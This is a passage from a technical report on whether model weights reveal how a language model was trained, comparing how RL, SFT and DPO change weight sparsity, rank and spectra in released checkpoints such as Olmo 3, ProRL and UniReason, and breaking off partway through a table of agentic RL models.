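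The checkpoints in the third pair come from before and after RL. The RL stage covered mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. Rewards came from programs and, for chat, from a second language model. Even this stage is probably only roughly on-policy, because Ettinger and colleagues' RL software generates responses while it updates the weights, so a response may come from a slightly older version of the model.

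An inspector with only the base and the final Think model could measure only the combined weight change from SFT, DPO and RL. The SFT update would probably be large enough to hide the other two, because SFT used a learning rate 625 times that of DPO and ran for nearly forty times as many steps.

The 32B Think model adds two complications and one unusually good comparison. Its base is an average of the last three checkpoints of a training run, and its SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two SFT runs with different learning rates. If the weights of the average are $a$ and $1-a$, the difference from the base is

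$$W_{\mathrm{SFT}}-W_{\mathrm{base}} = a\,\Delta W_1+(1-a)\,\Delta W_2,$$

which is still purely an SFT update but doesn't correspond to any single learning rate. The good comparison is between Olmo 3 Think, which Ai2 released after 750 RL steps, and Olmo 3.1 Think, where Ai2 continued the same run to 2,300 steps. This pair shows how a mark of RL grows with more RL, while the starting point and the recipe stay fixed.

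The Instruct model, which answers without written-out reasoning, is easier to misread. Ettinger and colleagues started its SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint because that improved its scores. Two SFT stages therefore separate the base from the Instruct SFT checkpoint, and the first used about thirteen times as many tokens as the second. *Coopshift* lists these two checkpoints as base and SFT. That may be harmless in a study of behaviour, but an inspector who subtracted one from the other would mostly be measuring the Think model's SFT. Ai2 also ran RL from two candidate DPO checkpoints and kept the better result, so the inspector should confirm that the final model was trained from the released DPO checkpoint.

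Instruct is also a useful negative example for detecting agentic RL, because it learned to use tools almost entirely by imitation. Its SFT data include about 228,000 tool-use examples, some of them recordings of GPT-5 searching the web, but its RL prompts cover only mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. On a standard test of function calling, the 7B model scored 48.9 after SFT and 49.8 after RL.

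The zero-RL runs are the simplest comparison because they apply RL directly to the 7B base, with no SFT or DPO in between, although the base had already seen some instruction data and reasoning traces during its own training. Ai2 did five of these runs, one each on mathematics, code, instruction following, chat, and a mixture of them, and later added two more. Ettinger and colleagues also tried rewarding responses at random, and the benchmark scores did not improve. The weights from that run would show how RL changes a model when the reward carries no information about the task, but the run isn't on their list of released models.

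### How far the collection can be trusted

Many of these runs are related, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ai2 made three of the best-documented model families, using overlapping code and data. Wu and colleagues list seven RL runs from various groups, but four start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation and three from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Alibaba's Qwen team pretrained the original models behind all seven. ProRL also starts from the DeepSeek distillation.

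Shared bases are an advantage for comparing training methods, since the pretrained weights can't explain a difference between two runs that both started from them. They are a handicap for estimating how often a test would fail on an unfamiliar model. Suppose a test makes no errors on $n$ independent cases. The highest error rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

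$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

If the seven successes were independent, the upper limit on the test's error rate would be 35%. If the test's errors depend entirely on the starting checkpoint, the seven runs count as only two independent cases and the limit is 78%. If the errors depend on who did the pretraining, there is only one case and the limit is 95%.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Wu and colleagues count Qwen2.5-Math-7B as an SFT model derived from Qwen2.5-7B, but the Qwen team made it by continued pretraining on a large amount of mathematical text. For SmolLM2, *Coopshift* notes that the SFT release lists a parent with an 8,000-token context, while *Coopshift*'s own comparison uses the published endpoint as the base. Anyone who subtracts that base could attribute a change in context length to SFT.

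The most serious weakness is that training method and learning rate vary together. Ettinger and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for SFT and DPO, and their SFT and DPO rates don't overlap. A classifier trained on these checkpoints could therefore score perfectly by detecting the learning rate alone. Other choices also change together. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports PPO for the smaller models and GRPO for the 32B model, for which Ai2 also chose the training settings separately, so the algorithm changes with model size. Raj and colleagues changed the rewards, the data and several other settings between their two RL runs, and they say they can't isolate the effect of any one reward.

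Two exceptions help a little. Olmo 3's 7B Instruct model was trained with DPO at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, more than twelve times the Think model's, with the same loss and batch size. By the calculation above, its weights could have moved about twenty times as far. The data and starting checkpoint differ, but neither stage is RL, so a large difference in the share of changed weights would show how much that share can vary between non-RL stages. The other exception is Gnani.AI's SFT, whose peak learning rate was a hundredth of the 7B Think model's. The company chose slow SFT for its own reasons, so it isn't only a method that a dishonest developer might use to imitate RL.

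How well small open models represent frontier systems depends on what the test measures. Rounding in bf16 works the same way at any model size, so an inspector who knew a frontier run's learning rate, length and storage format could apply that part of the analysis to it. But the amount of RL may be very different. Gnani.AI's run lasted 40 steps and took 763 GPU-hours. Extending Olmo 3.1 Think took about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly 12% of what Ai2 used for the main pretraining phase, and scores were still rising when the compute ran out. The two largest models in the table, R1-Zero at 671 billion parameters and Tülu 3 at 405 billion, had no agentic RL. If a test fails on Olmo 3, that is a good reason to reject it, but passing is much weaker evidence that it would work on a model trained for months with RL on long tasks with tools.

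### What a balanced set would contain

A balanced set of training runs would remove the correlation between method and learning rate. It would include RL, SFT on outside text, SFT on the model's own correct answers, DPO and on-policy distillation from each base model, each at two learning rates and for the same number of steps. The methods' learning rates have to overlap at the low end, since Miahi and Belilovsky's RL runs broke down above about $5\times10^{-6}$. Half of the runs would use single-turn problems and half would use tasks with tools, with SFT on recorded tool use as the control for agentic RL. Every run would save both 32-bit and bf16 weights at regular intervals.

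That makes 20 runs per base, or 120 for six bases from six laboratories. Ettinger and colleagues report that one pass through the RL data for a 7B model takes seven days on five machines. With eight GPUs per machine and their price of $2 per GPU-hour, one pass costs about $13,000. If every run cost that much, all 120 would cost about $1.6 million, less than the $2.75 million they estimate for training Olmo 3 Think 32B. SFT and DPO runs would be cheaper because the model doesn't have to generate text during training, but runs on agentic tasks could well cost more.

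The number of independent bases is a tighter limit than money. Even if a test made no errors on the six bases, its error rate on an unfamiliar base could still be as high as 39%. Lowering that upper bound to below 5% would take 59 bases without an error. Pretraining small models from scratch, as EvoLM did, could supply that many, but models of 1 or 4 billion parameters are even less like the systems an inspector would most want to check.

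## How many weights change in released models

An inspector who has a model and its true base can start by comparing them weight by weight and counting how many are the same. Write $\theta^0$ for the $n$ weights before a stage of training and $\theta^1$ for the weights after it. The update sparsity is

$$\mathrm{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1)=1-\frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that aren't zero. A sparsity of 80% means that 80% of the stored weights are the same after training. It doesn't mean that the model has fewer weights or uses fewer of them.

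### What counts as unchanged

Researchers use different tolerances for "the same". Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, treat two bf16 weights as equal if they differ by at most $10^{-5}$, and they also give results for tolerances of $10^{-6}$ and below. Zhu and colleagues use a relative rule instead, under which a weight is unchanged if

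$$|\hat w-w|\le 10^{-3}\max(|w|,|\hat w|).$$

Two different bf16 numbers differ by at least $2^{-8}$, or about 0.4%, of the larger one, so the relative rule passes only bit-identical weights when both files are in bf16.

Suppose training moves a weight of $2^{-10}$, about 0.00098, to the next bf16 value, which is $7.6\times10^{-6}$ higher. The weight counts as changed under the relative rule and under an absolute tolerance of $10^{-6}$, but not under a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. For a weight near 0.02, the next value is $1.2\times10^{-4}$ away, so moving to it counts as a change under all three rules. The $10^{-5}$ rule can miss a change only in weights smaller than about 0.002, where neighbouring bf16 values are less than $10^{-5}$ apart.

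When both files are in bf16, the $10^{-5}$ rule can overstate sparsity but not understate it. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the rule can understate sparsity, giving the example of 1024.001 and 1024.002, which differ by more than $10^{-5}$ but round to the same bf16 value. Neither number can occur in a bf16 file, so this error arises only in comparisons of 32-bit weights.

The tolerance affects the share of weights counted as unchanged far more for some models than for others. For DeepSeekMath's RL model, Mukherjee and colleagues found 68.1% of weights unchanged at a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ and 68.5% at $10^{-5}$. For Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained with PPO, they found 52.5% and 80.8%. At least 28% of that model's weights must therefore be smaller than about 0.002.

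### The first survey

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released checkpoints from before and after what they call RL, covering seven algorithms and ten models. At the $10^{-5}$ tolerance, between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights were unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged, although its RL run lasted more than 8,000 steps. Three SFT stages, two from Tülu 3 and one from Eurus-2 (a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model), left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

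The paper's definition of RL includes DPO and three other preference methods: KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad, and ORPO and SimPO, which learn from preference pairs without a frozen reference model. All four methods can train a model without having it generate text. Only four of the ten models were trained with RL in the narrow sense, using PPO, GRPO or PRIME, an online method that also trains its own reward model. In those four, 68.5%, 77.0%, 80.8% and 86.0% of weights were unchanged, an average of 78%. In the six preference-trained models, the share ranged from 76.9% to 96.0% and averaged 86%. Treating a high share of unchanged weights as a sign of RL would have flagged all ten models, including the six that had no RL in the narrow sense.

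The range is also less reliable than it looks. An appendix reports 53.2% for a second ORPO model, well below the stated minimum. It also gives 76.4% for a SimPO model that the main table lists at 86.5%, apparently because the main table names the wrong model. At a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, the figure for the KTO model at the top of the range falls from 96.0% to 71.8%.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. As evidence, they report that SFT on rejection-sampled answers left 91.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights unchanged, and that a version which repeats the sampling left 69.4% unchanged. A test for RL based on sparsity would wrongly flag both models. GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one, so the penalty made little difference.

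Mukherjee and colleagues have weaker evidence that training on unfamiliar text produces dense updates. They cite Zephyr, a DPO model with only 7.7% of its weights unchanged, as a case of DPO without earlier SFT. But *Coopshift* lists an SFT checkpoint between Zephyr's base model and its DPO model. If Mukherjee and colleagues compared the DPO model with the base, SFT may have caused most of the changes they counted.

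### Do different runs change the same weights?

If RL always changed the same set of weights, an inspector could check whether those weights had changed. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two runs from the same starting checkpoint and measured the share of weights changed by one run that the other run also changed. If the two sets were unrelated, this share would equal the fraction of all weights that the other run changed.

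| What differed between runs A and B | Share of A's changed weights that B also changed (chance) | Share of B's changed weights that A also changed (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The overlap is well above chance in every row. The runs in the first two rows all used DPO, and the last row compares a DPO model with a PRIME model, so the table shows that DPO and RL tend to change some of the same weights. This makes the location of the changes less useful for telling the two methods apart. The chance figures are based on every weight being equally likely to change, but small weights change more easily in bf16.

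Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They trained a model in full, noted which weights had changed, and trained it again from the same start with every other weight frozen. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME. The partly frozen models did at least as well as the fully trained ones. With DPO, the partly frozen model averaged 41.9 over five benchmarks, compared with 40.3 for the fully trained model. With PRIME, it scored 72.2 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8.

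The final weights also mostly agreed, with 94.0% equal within $10^{-5}$ for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of that agreement was guaranteed, because the frozen weights hadn't changed in the full run either. If the full PRIME run left 77% of weights unchanged, as in the released model, then only about 59% of the remaining weights matched. All the weights agreed within $10^{-4}$, but at PRIME's learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ a weight takes about 200 steps in one direction to move that far.

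Rounding would also explain why freezing did no harm. The model computes with bf16 weights, so freezing a weight whose bf16 value never changes doesn't affect the model's outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 70% of the weights in the PRIME run as untouched during training. But nearly all weights had non-zero gradients in Miahi and Belilovsky's RL runs, so many of these "untouched" weights probably changed by too little to alter their bf16 values.

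### A recount with the stricter rule

Zhu and colleagues repeated the survey on newer models with their relative rule. The table gives all their results, with SFT first.

| Starting checkpoint | Trained model | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
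| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v2 | REINFORCE++ | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | GRPO | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Archer-Code-1.5B | GRPO | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B | DAPO | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B RL | GRPO | 68.3% |
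| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | DAPO | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Zhu and colleagues' own model | DAPO | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | GRPO | 91.7% |

Every RL model in the table has a larger share of unchanged weights than every SFT model. Any cut-off between 19% and 36% would classify all fifteen models correctly, but only three of them are SFT models. The table also has no preference-trained models, which caused problems in the first survey.

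SFT and RL models overlap in a similar survey by Wu and colleagues, who used the $10^{-5}$ tolerance. One SFT model, MiniMath, had 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while a model trained with GPG, another online RL method, had only 46.5%, so no cut-off classifies all thirteen of their models correctly.

The two surveys also give different figures for the same checkpoints. For DeepScaleR, Wu and colleagues report 77.4% of weights unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues report 53.8%. For DeepCoder, the figures are 70.3% and 45.5%. The tolerance probably explains only a small part of these roughly 24-point gaps. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a related model, Miahi and Belilovsky found that only 5% of weights are smaller than 0.0016, so perhaps 6% are small enough for the two rules to give different results.

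The file format may explain the rest. If a release stores 32-bit weights and nobody rounds them to bf16 first, the relative rule counts a weight of 0.02 as changed once it has moved by more than $2\times10^{-5}$. Its bf16 value wouldn't change until it had moved about $6\times10^{-5}$. Or one group may have left out the table of token vectors, which RL seldom changes, according to Wu and colleagues. Before comparing a new measurement with a published one, an inspector should reproduce some of the published figures with the same code.

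A third count, in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), also found that RL changed fewer weights than SFT, with about 20% moving by more than $10^{-5}$ in RL and 93% in SFT. The average size of the update (its $L_2$ norm) was about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT, a ratio of nearly 250. That suggests the size of the update is at least as good a clue to the training method as the share of weights that changed, although both depend on the learning rate.

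None of these surveys gives a separate count for agentic RL. Wu and colleagues note that the RL-trained agents in an earlier study of model merging had relatively low update sparsity, similar to SFT models. If that is typical of agents, a test based on unchanged weights would miss agentic RL, which may be the kind of training an inspector cares about most.

### Longer runs change more weights

Among the RL-trained models in Zhu and colleagues' table, the two ProRL models had the smallest shares of unchanged weights, at 38.4% and 36.3%. Three other runs from the same starting checkpoint, on mathematics or code alone, left 45.5% to 53.8% unchanged. The first ProRL model was trained for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, so the runs differ in data as well as length. But more weights also changed as training continued within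 single runs. Zhu and colleagues found that the share of changed weights in a run from this checkpoint grew from step 240 to step 720, and again by step 1,200. Wu and colleagues saw sparsity fall gradually during PPO in both sizes of EvoLM model, while accuracy went up and down.

Mukherjee and colleagues followed 21 checkpoints of a PRIME run and saw the share of unchanged weights fall, then seem to level off at around 80%. They conjecture that the number of steps matters mostly early in training, and point out that R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps and still had 86.0% of its weights unchanged. R1-Zero may be a poor test of this, because DeepSeek distributes both R1-Zero and its base in FP8. FP8 values are about 16 times as far apart as bf16 values, so a weight has to move much further before its stored value changes. Mukherjee and colleagues list all their models as bf16,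 but converting an FP8 file to bf16 doesn't restore the lost precision.

A curve can also look as if it is levelling off when it isn't. Take again the weight near 0.02 whose gradient is pure noise, now at a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, as in Zhu and colleagues' own runs. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that its stored value is unchanged after $T$ steps is

$$P(T)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{6.1\times10^{-5}}{10^{-6}\sqrt{T}}\right)-1.$$

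This gives a chance of about 73% after 3,000 steps, 46% after 10,000 and 15% after 100,000. In long runs, the chance falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. If the gradient pushes the weight consistently in one direction, the change shows much sooner. A learning rate that shrinks during training would slow the decline.

The calculation is only a rough guide, but 15% is within the range that both surveys found for SFT, so a frontier model could have had enough RL to look like an SFT model by this measure. Mukherjee and colleagues accept that their models might all be undertrained and that sparsity might fall much further with more steps, but they doubt that such long training would be practical because of the risk of overfitting. It seems more practical than they suggest, given that Olmo 3.1 Think's scores were still rising after 2,300 RL steps.

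Checkpoints from within a run would give an inspector a better measure than the starting and final weights alone. Mukherjee and colleagues found that only about 7% of weights changed between consecutive PRIME checkpoints, while about three times as many changed over the whole run. An inspector who knew the number of steps between two checkpoints could estimate how fast the weights were changing, and this rate would depend less on how long the developer had trained. It would still depend on the learning rate, so SFT at a low learning rate could produce the same result.

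### What a survey of checkpoints can show

In the released models surveyed, RL usually leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does. The surveys can't show that RL is the reason, because the developers also chose different learning rates, run lengths and data for the two. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) lists the learning rates used to train several of the checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues analyzed. For Eurus-2, the developers used $2\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $5\times10^{-7}$ for RL with PRIME, a factor of 40. That difference alone could explain why the RL stage changed fewer weights.

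Learning rate alone doesn't explain every case. Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model went through SFT at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, only twice that of Math-Shepherd's PPO run, yet SFT left at most 15% of its weights unchanged. The number of steps, the data and the size of the weights may all have contributed. Data can make a large difference even without RL. In Mukherjee and colleagues' own DPO runs from one Tülu 3 checkpoint, training on Tülu's preference data left 63.3% of weights unchanged, while training on pairs made from PRIME's data left 85.4% unchanged. The runs may also have differed in number of steps, since each made one pass through its data.

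The UniReason pair is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in these surveys. Its developers trained the same 14-billion-parameter base model separately by SFT and by RL, and the two models did about equally well on mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RL left 68.3%. Neither the base model nor the final mathematics score can explain this difference, but the developers may have used different learning rates, numbers of steps or training text.

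## Which weights change, and the rank and spectrum of the update

The share of changed weights depends heavily on the learning rate and the length of the run, so an inspector would also want to know where the changes are and what pattern they form. In a DPO model and a PRIME model, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were similarly sparse in nearly every layer and every type of matrix. Only the layer normalization weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer, hardly changed. Rounding could explain this. These weights are often close to 1, where bf16 values can be 0.0078 apart, and a weight has to move half that distance before its stored value changes. At PRIME's learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, that would take about 7,800 steps in one direction.

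To find a finer pattern, an inspector has to look at each matrix as a whole.

### Singular values and four measures

Take the matrix

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix maps (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum with one term for each singular value. Here the singular values are 3 and 1, and (1, 1) is the principal direction. In most matrices, the input and output directions differ.

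Suppose training adds 0.1 to the top-left entry. The singular values become about 3.05 and 1.05, and the principal direction turns by 1.4 degrees. An inspector can measure both effects in a large matrix. If the columns of $U_{0,k}$ and $U_{+,k}$ are the top $k$ output directions before and after training, the principal angles $\psi_i$ between them satisfy

$$\cos\psi_i=\sigma_i\!\left(U_{0,k}^{\top}U_{+,k}\right),$$

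and the same formula works for the input directions. The normalized spectral shift measures how far the singular values moved:

$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac{\|\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|_2}.$$

It is 2.2% in the example. An inspector needs both measures, because a pure rotation doesn't change the singular values and a pure strengthening doesn't change the directions.

The other two measures concern individual weights. The principal weights are those at the positions of the largest entries, say the top half, in a matrix rebuilt from only the top $k$ terms of the original. The low-magnitude weights are the smallest entries of the original matrix. The overlap with either set is the share of changed weights that are in it. If training changed 200 weights and 70 of them are in the principal half, the overlap is 35%, compared with 50% by chance.

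### What RL and SFT do to the spectrum

Zhu and colleagues compared the spectra of three sets of models: an 8-billion-parameter model trained by SFT and then RL, a long RL run on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the UniReason pair. In each set, RL rotated the top singular directions only slightly and barely changed the singular values. SFT rotated the directions much further and changed the singular values more.

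The size of the update could account for all of this. A standard bound, which Zhu and colleagues also use, implies

$$\mathrm{NSS}\;\le\;\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_0\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An update that is small relative to the matrix can't shift the spectrum much, whatever produced it. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, SFT updates were nearly 250 times as large as RL updates. Random noise also preserves the spectrum well. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a small random update shifts the singular values by only about 1/64 of the limit. Before comparing two models, an inspector should therefore divide each shift by its limit. In the small example, this ratio is 0.71.

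The positions of the changed weights raise a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed principal weights less often than expected by chance and low-magnitude weights more often. Many of the principal weights that did change were also low-magnitude, and excluding those further lowered the overlap between changed and principal weights. They conclude that RL avoids principal weights while SFT targets them.

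Rounding would produce the same result for RL, because principal weights tend to be large. Comparing principal weights with other weights of the same magnitude, or repeating the measurement on 32-bit weights, could separate the two explanations. For SFT, Zhu and colleagues rely mainly on earlier fine-tuning methods that train only principal weights. The overlap measure would have been little help there, because 99.4% of the weights in their 8-billion-parameter SFT model changed, so its overlap with any half of the weights must be between 49.7% and 50.3%.

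They also ran RL with some weights frozen. After 500 steps, training all the weights gave an average score of 58.6 on four mathematics benchmarks. Training only the principal half gave 55.4, and training only the other half gave 56.9. Training every weight that was either low-magnitude or outside the principal half, 74% of the total, gave 58.4, compared with 56.9 for a random selection of the same size. These results are useful for training, but they don't rule out rounding. The model computes with bf16 weights, so fewer changes reach its outputs if only large weights can change.

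Rounding is a less plausible explanation for the results of a test with LoRA. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts its thin matrices from the principal directions and so trains those directions first. Under RL, it did no better than ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier. RL therefore seems to tolerate large changes to the principal directions poorly, but the test doesn't show whether a small SFT update would also avoid them.

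### The rotation experiment

Zhu and colleagues measured how much five RL runs changed the same weights when they started from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both changed by the number that at least one changed. In the matrices of one layer, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes, mostly along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the attention output matrix. In one run, the stripes were already visible at step 240 and were in the same places at step 1,200. RL-trained Llama and Mistral models had similar stripes.

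The rotation experiment, described briefly above, was meant to find the cause. For a single attention head with value matrix $W_v$ and output matrix $W_o$, choose any rotation $R$ and set $W_v'=W_vR$ and $W_o'=W_oR$. Then

$$W_v'W_o'^{\top}=W_vRR^{\top}W_o^{\top}=W_vW_o^{\top},$$

so the layer computes exactly what it did before. Zhu and colleagues rotated layer 25 this way, and both rotated layer 20 and shuffled its heads. The shared pattern disappeared in those two layers only.

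Zhu and colleagues attribute the shared pattern to the pretrained model's geometry. But the rotation also changes the individual weights, while preserving the singular values of both matrices and carrying their principal directions along with it. For example, rotating two neighbouring weights of 0.02 and 0.0001 by 45 degrees turns them into roughly 0.0142 and 0.0141. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the small weight's stored value would have changed after one step. After the rotation, each weight needs about 30 steps in the same direction to change. The rounding explanation therefore also predicts that the old pattern will disappear.

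So the experiment doesn't show that principal directions cause the pattern. A more telling test would check whether RL favours the weights that are small in the rotated layer.

### Full rank and nearly rank one

The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that aren't zero. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices in four models had average ranks of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that a rank-one update is enough to reproduce nearly all of an RL-trained model's reasoning performance.

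These findings are compatible because rank ignores how large the singular values are. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 0.5. Its rank is 100, but its stable rank is

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}=\frac{10^2+99\times0.5^2}{10^2}=\frac{124.75}{100}\approx1.25.$$

One direction carries 80% of the squared size. Shrinking the other ninety-nine values to a millionth would still leave the rank at 100.

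An inspector can learn almost nothing from a rank near the maximum, since random noise of any size gives a matrix full rank. Two of the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues measured were trained with DPO and KTO, not RL. A sparse update can also have full rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix affects 0.02% of its weights but gives a full-rank update.

Cai and colleagues tested the effect of the top direction by keeping only $\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$, the strongest term of each matrix's update, scaling it up to the size of the full update and adding it to the base model. Their main experiment covered eight models, five RL algorithms, SFT and distillation, though the paper's introduction gives totals of thirteen models and ten algorithms. The rank-one versions of the RL models kept 99.17% of the full models' accuracy on average. The SFT and distilled models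 needed many more terms, so Cai and colleagues call rank-one dominance distinctive of RL.

The 99.17% figure overstates how much of RL's gain the rank-one version keeps, because it compares total accuracy. If a base model scores 70 and RL raises it to 80, a rank-one version with 99.17% of the final accuracy scores 79.3, which is 93% of the gain. The unchanged base model would already count as 87.5%. Cai and colleagues also rescaled the top term to the size of the full update, so if it made up only a tenth of that size, they would have added it at ten times its natural strength. The result therefore shows that this direction contains most of the skill, but not that the rest of the update is small.

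The comparison with SFT also doesn't isolate the training method. The SFT and distillation updates were ten to a hundred times as large as the RL updates, and the main experiment included no DPO or rejection-sampling models. A short SFT run might pass the same test, based on Thinking Machines' information argument. To apply the test to an unfamiliar model, an inspector would need the true base model and a benchmark for the skill that training added, and would still not know the test's false-positive rate.

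Later work uses "rank one" in a different sense. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, saved a checkpoint after every step of a run, wrote each update to a matrix as one long row of numbers and stacked the rows. They found that one direction describes most of this stack, so that

$$\Delta W_t\approx c_t\,V,$$

where $V$ is a fixed matrix and $c_t$ grows almost linearly with the step $t$. The run moves along a nearly straight line. $V$ itself can have any rank, so this finding neither confirms nor contradicts the one by Cai and colleagues. If every step added the same full-rank matrix, the stack would have rank one and every update would have full rank.

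Wei and colleagues used the line to predict later checkpoints. From the first 75 of 500 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they predicted a model that scored 71.6% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 71.5% for the real run. But extrapolating too far could make a model much worse. A prediction for step 1,000 of Qwen3-8B-Base from its first 50 steps scored 22.7%, compared with 73.9% for the untrained base. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) instead fits a curve to the rank-one parts of LoRA updates, so researchers disagree about whether the updates follow a straight line.

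Some of this regularity would appear without any learning. If a matrix's weights followed a random walk, the leading direction would account for about 84% of the variation in the top five, and a straight line would fit its growth with an $R^2$ of about 0.96. Wei and colleagues found 81.4% in one representative matrix, and the $R^2$ of their fits mostly exceeded 0.98. The benchmark scores are better evidence of a real direction, because a random walk wouldn't improve them. But Wei and colleagues trained all three models with GRPO on mathematics, so their results can't show whether SFT runs are any less linear.

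### Shared positions, unrelated directions

If RL runs change many of the same weights, one might expect the updates themselves to be similar. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* found the opposite. Its experiments trained the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, and compared the updates by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\Delta W_1,\Delta W_2)=\frac{\langle\Delta W_1,\Delta W_2\rangle}{\|\Delta W_1\|_F\,\|\Delta W_2\|_F},$$

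which is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones. Between RL updates for different tasks it averaged about $10^{-5}$. Between SFT updates it ranged in size from about 0.1 to nearly 1, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions.

A map of changed positions records whether each weight changed but not in which direction. If one run changes four weights by (+1, +1, −1, −1) and another changes the same four by (+1, −1, +1, −1), the positions overlap completely, but the cosine between the updates is 0. For two updates to $n$ weights with random signs, the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, or $2.6\times10^{-5}$ for 1.5 billion weights. The RL updates for two tasks were therefore about as unrelated as two random updates.

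The paper explains the difference by the way GRPO weights its responses. The advantages within a group add up to zero, so if $S_k$ is the gradient for response $k$ and $\bar S$ is the group's average,

$$\sum_kA_kS_k=\sum_kA_k\,(S_k-\bar S).$$

Features that all the responses share, such as the layout of an answer, cancel out. They don't cancel out in SFT, where the examples for mathematics and code may well push the model toward the same layout.

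This may give GRPO too much of the credit. When the model samples its own text, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero even without subtracting a group mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=0.$$

The updates would then lack the shared component because the text is on-policy, and SFT on the model's own fresh correct answers should also give nearly orthogonal updates. The paper's other argument, that small and sparse updates tend to be orthogonal, is weaker, because cosine similarity does not depend on the updates' size, and sparsity lowers it only if the two runs change different weights.

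Both studies started from the same checkpoint, but Zhu and colleagues measured overlap after training every weight, while *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* used LoRA. This makes the link between the two findings weaker than it could be. Measuring overlap and cosine on the same pair of models would strengthen it and take little effort. Meanwhile, an inspector who finds that a suspect model and a known RL model have many changed positions in common shouldn't infer that they learned the same thing.

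### Checkpoints trained by agentic RL

For an inspector of agents, the most important result concerns the six agents and two preference-trained models that Zhu and colleagues examined.

| Trained model | Starting checkpoint | Method | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-Agent-WebResearch-8B | Qwen3-8B | GRPO | Web research |
| VT-deepsearch-8B | Qwen3-8B | GRPO | Multi-step search |
| VT-SWE-8B | Qwen3-8B | GRPO | Software engineering |
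| AgentFlow planner 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Flow-GRPO | Planning |
| GiGPO WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GiGPO | Simulated online shopping |
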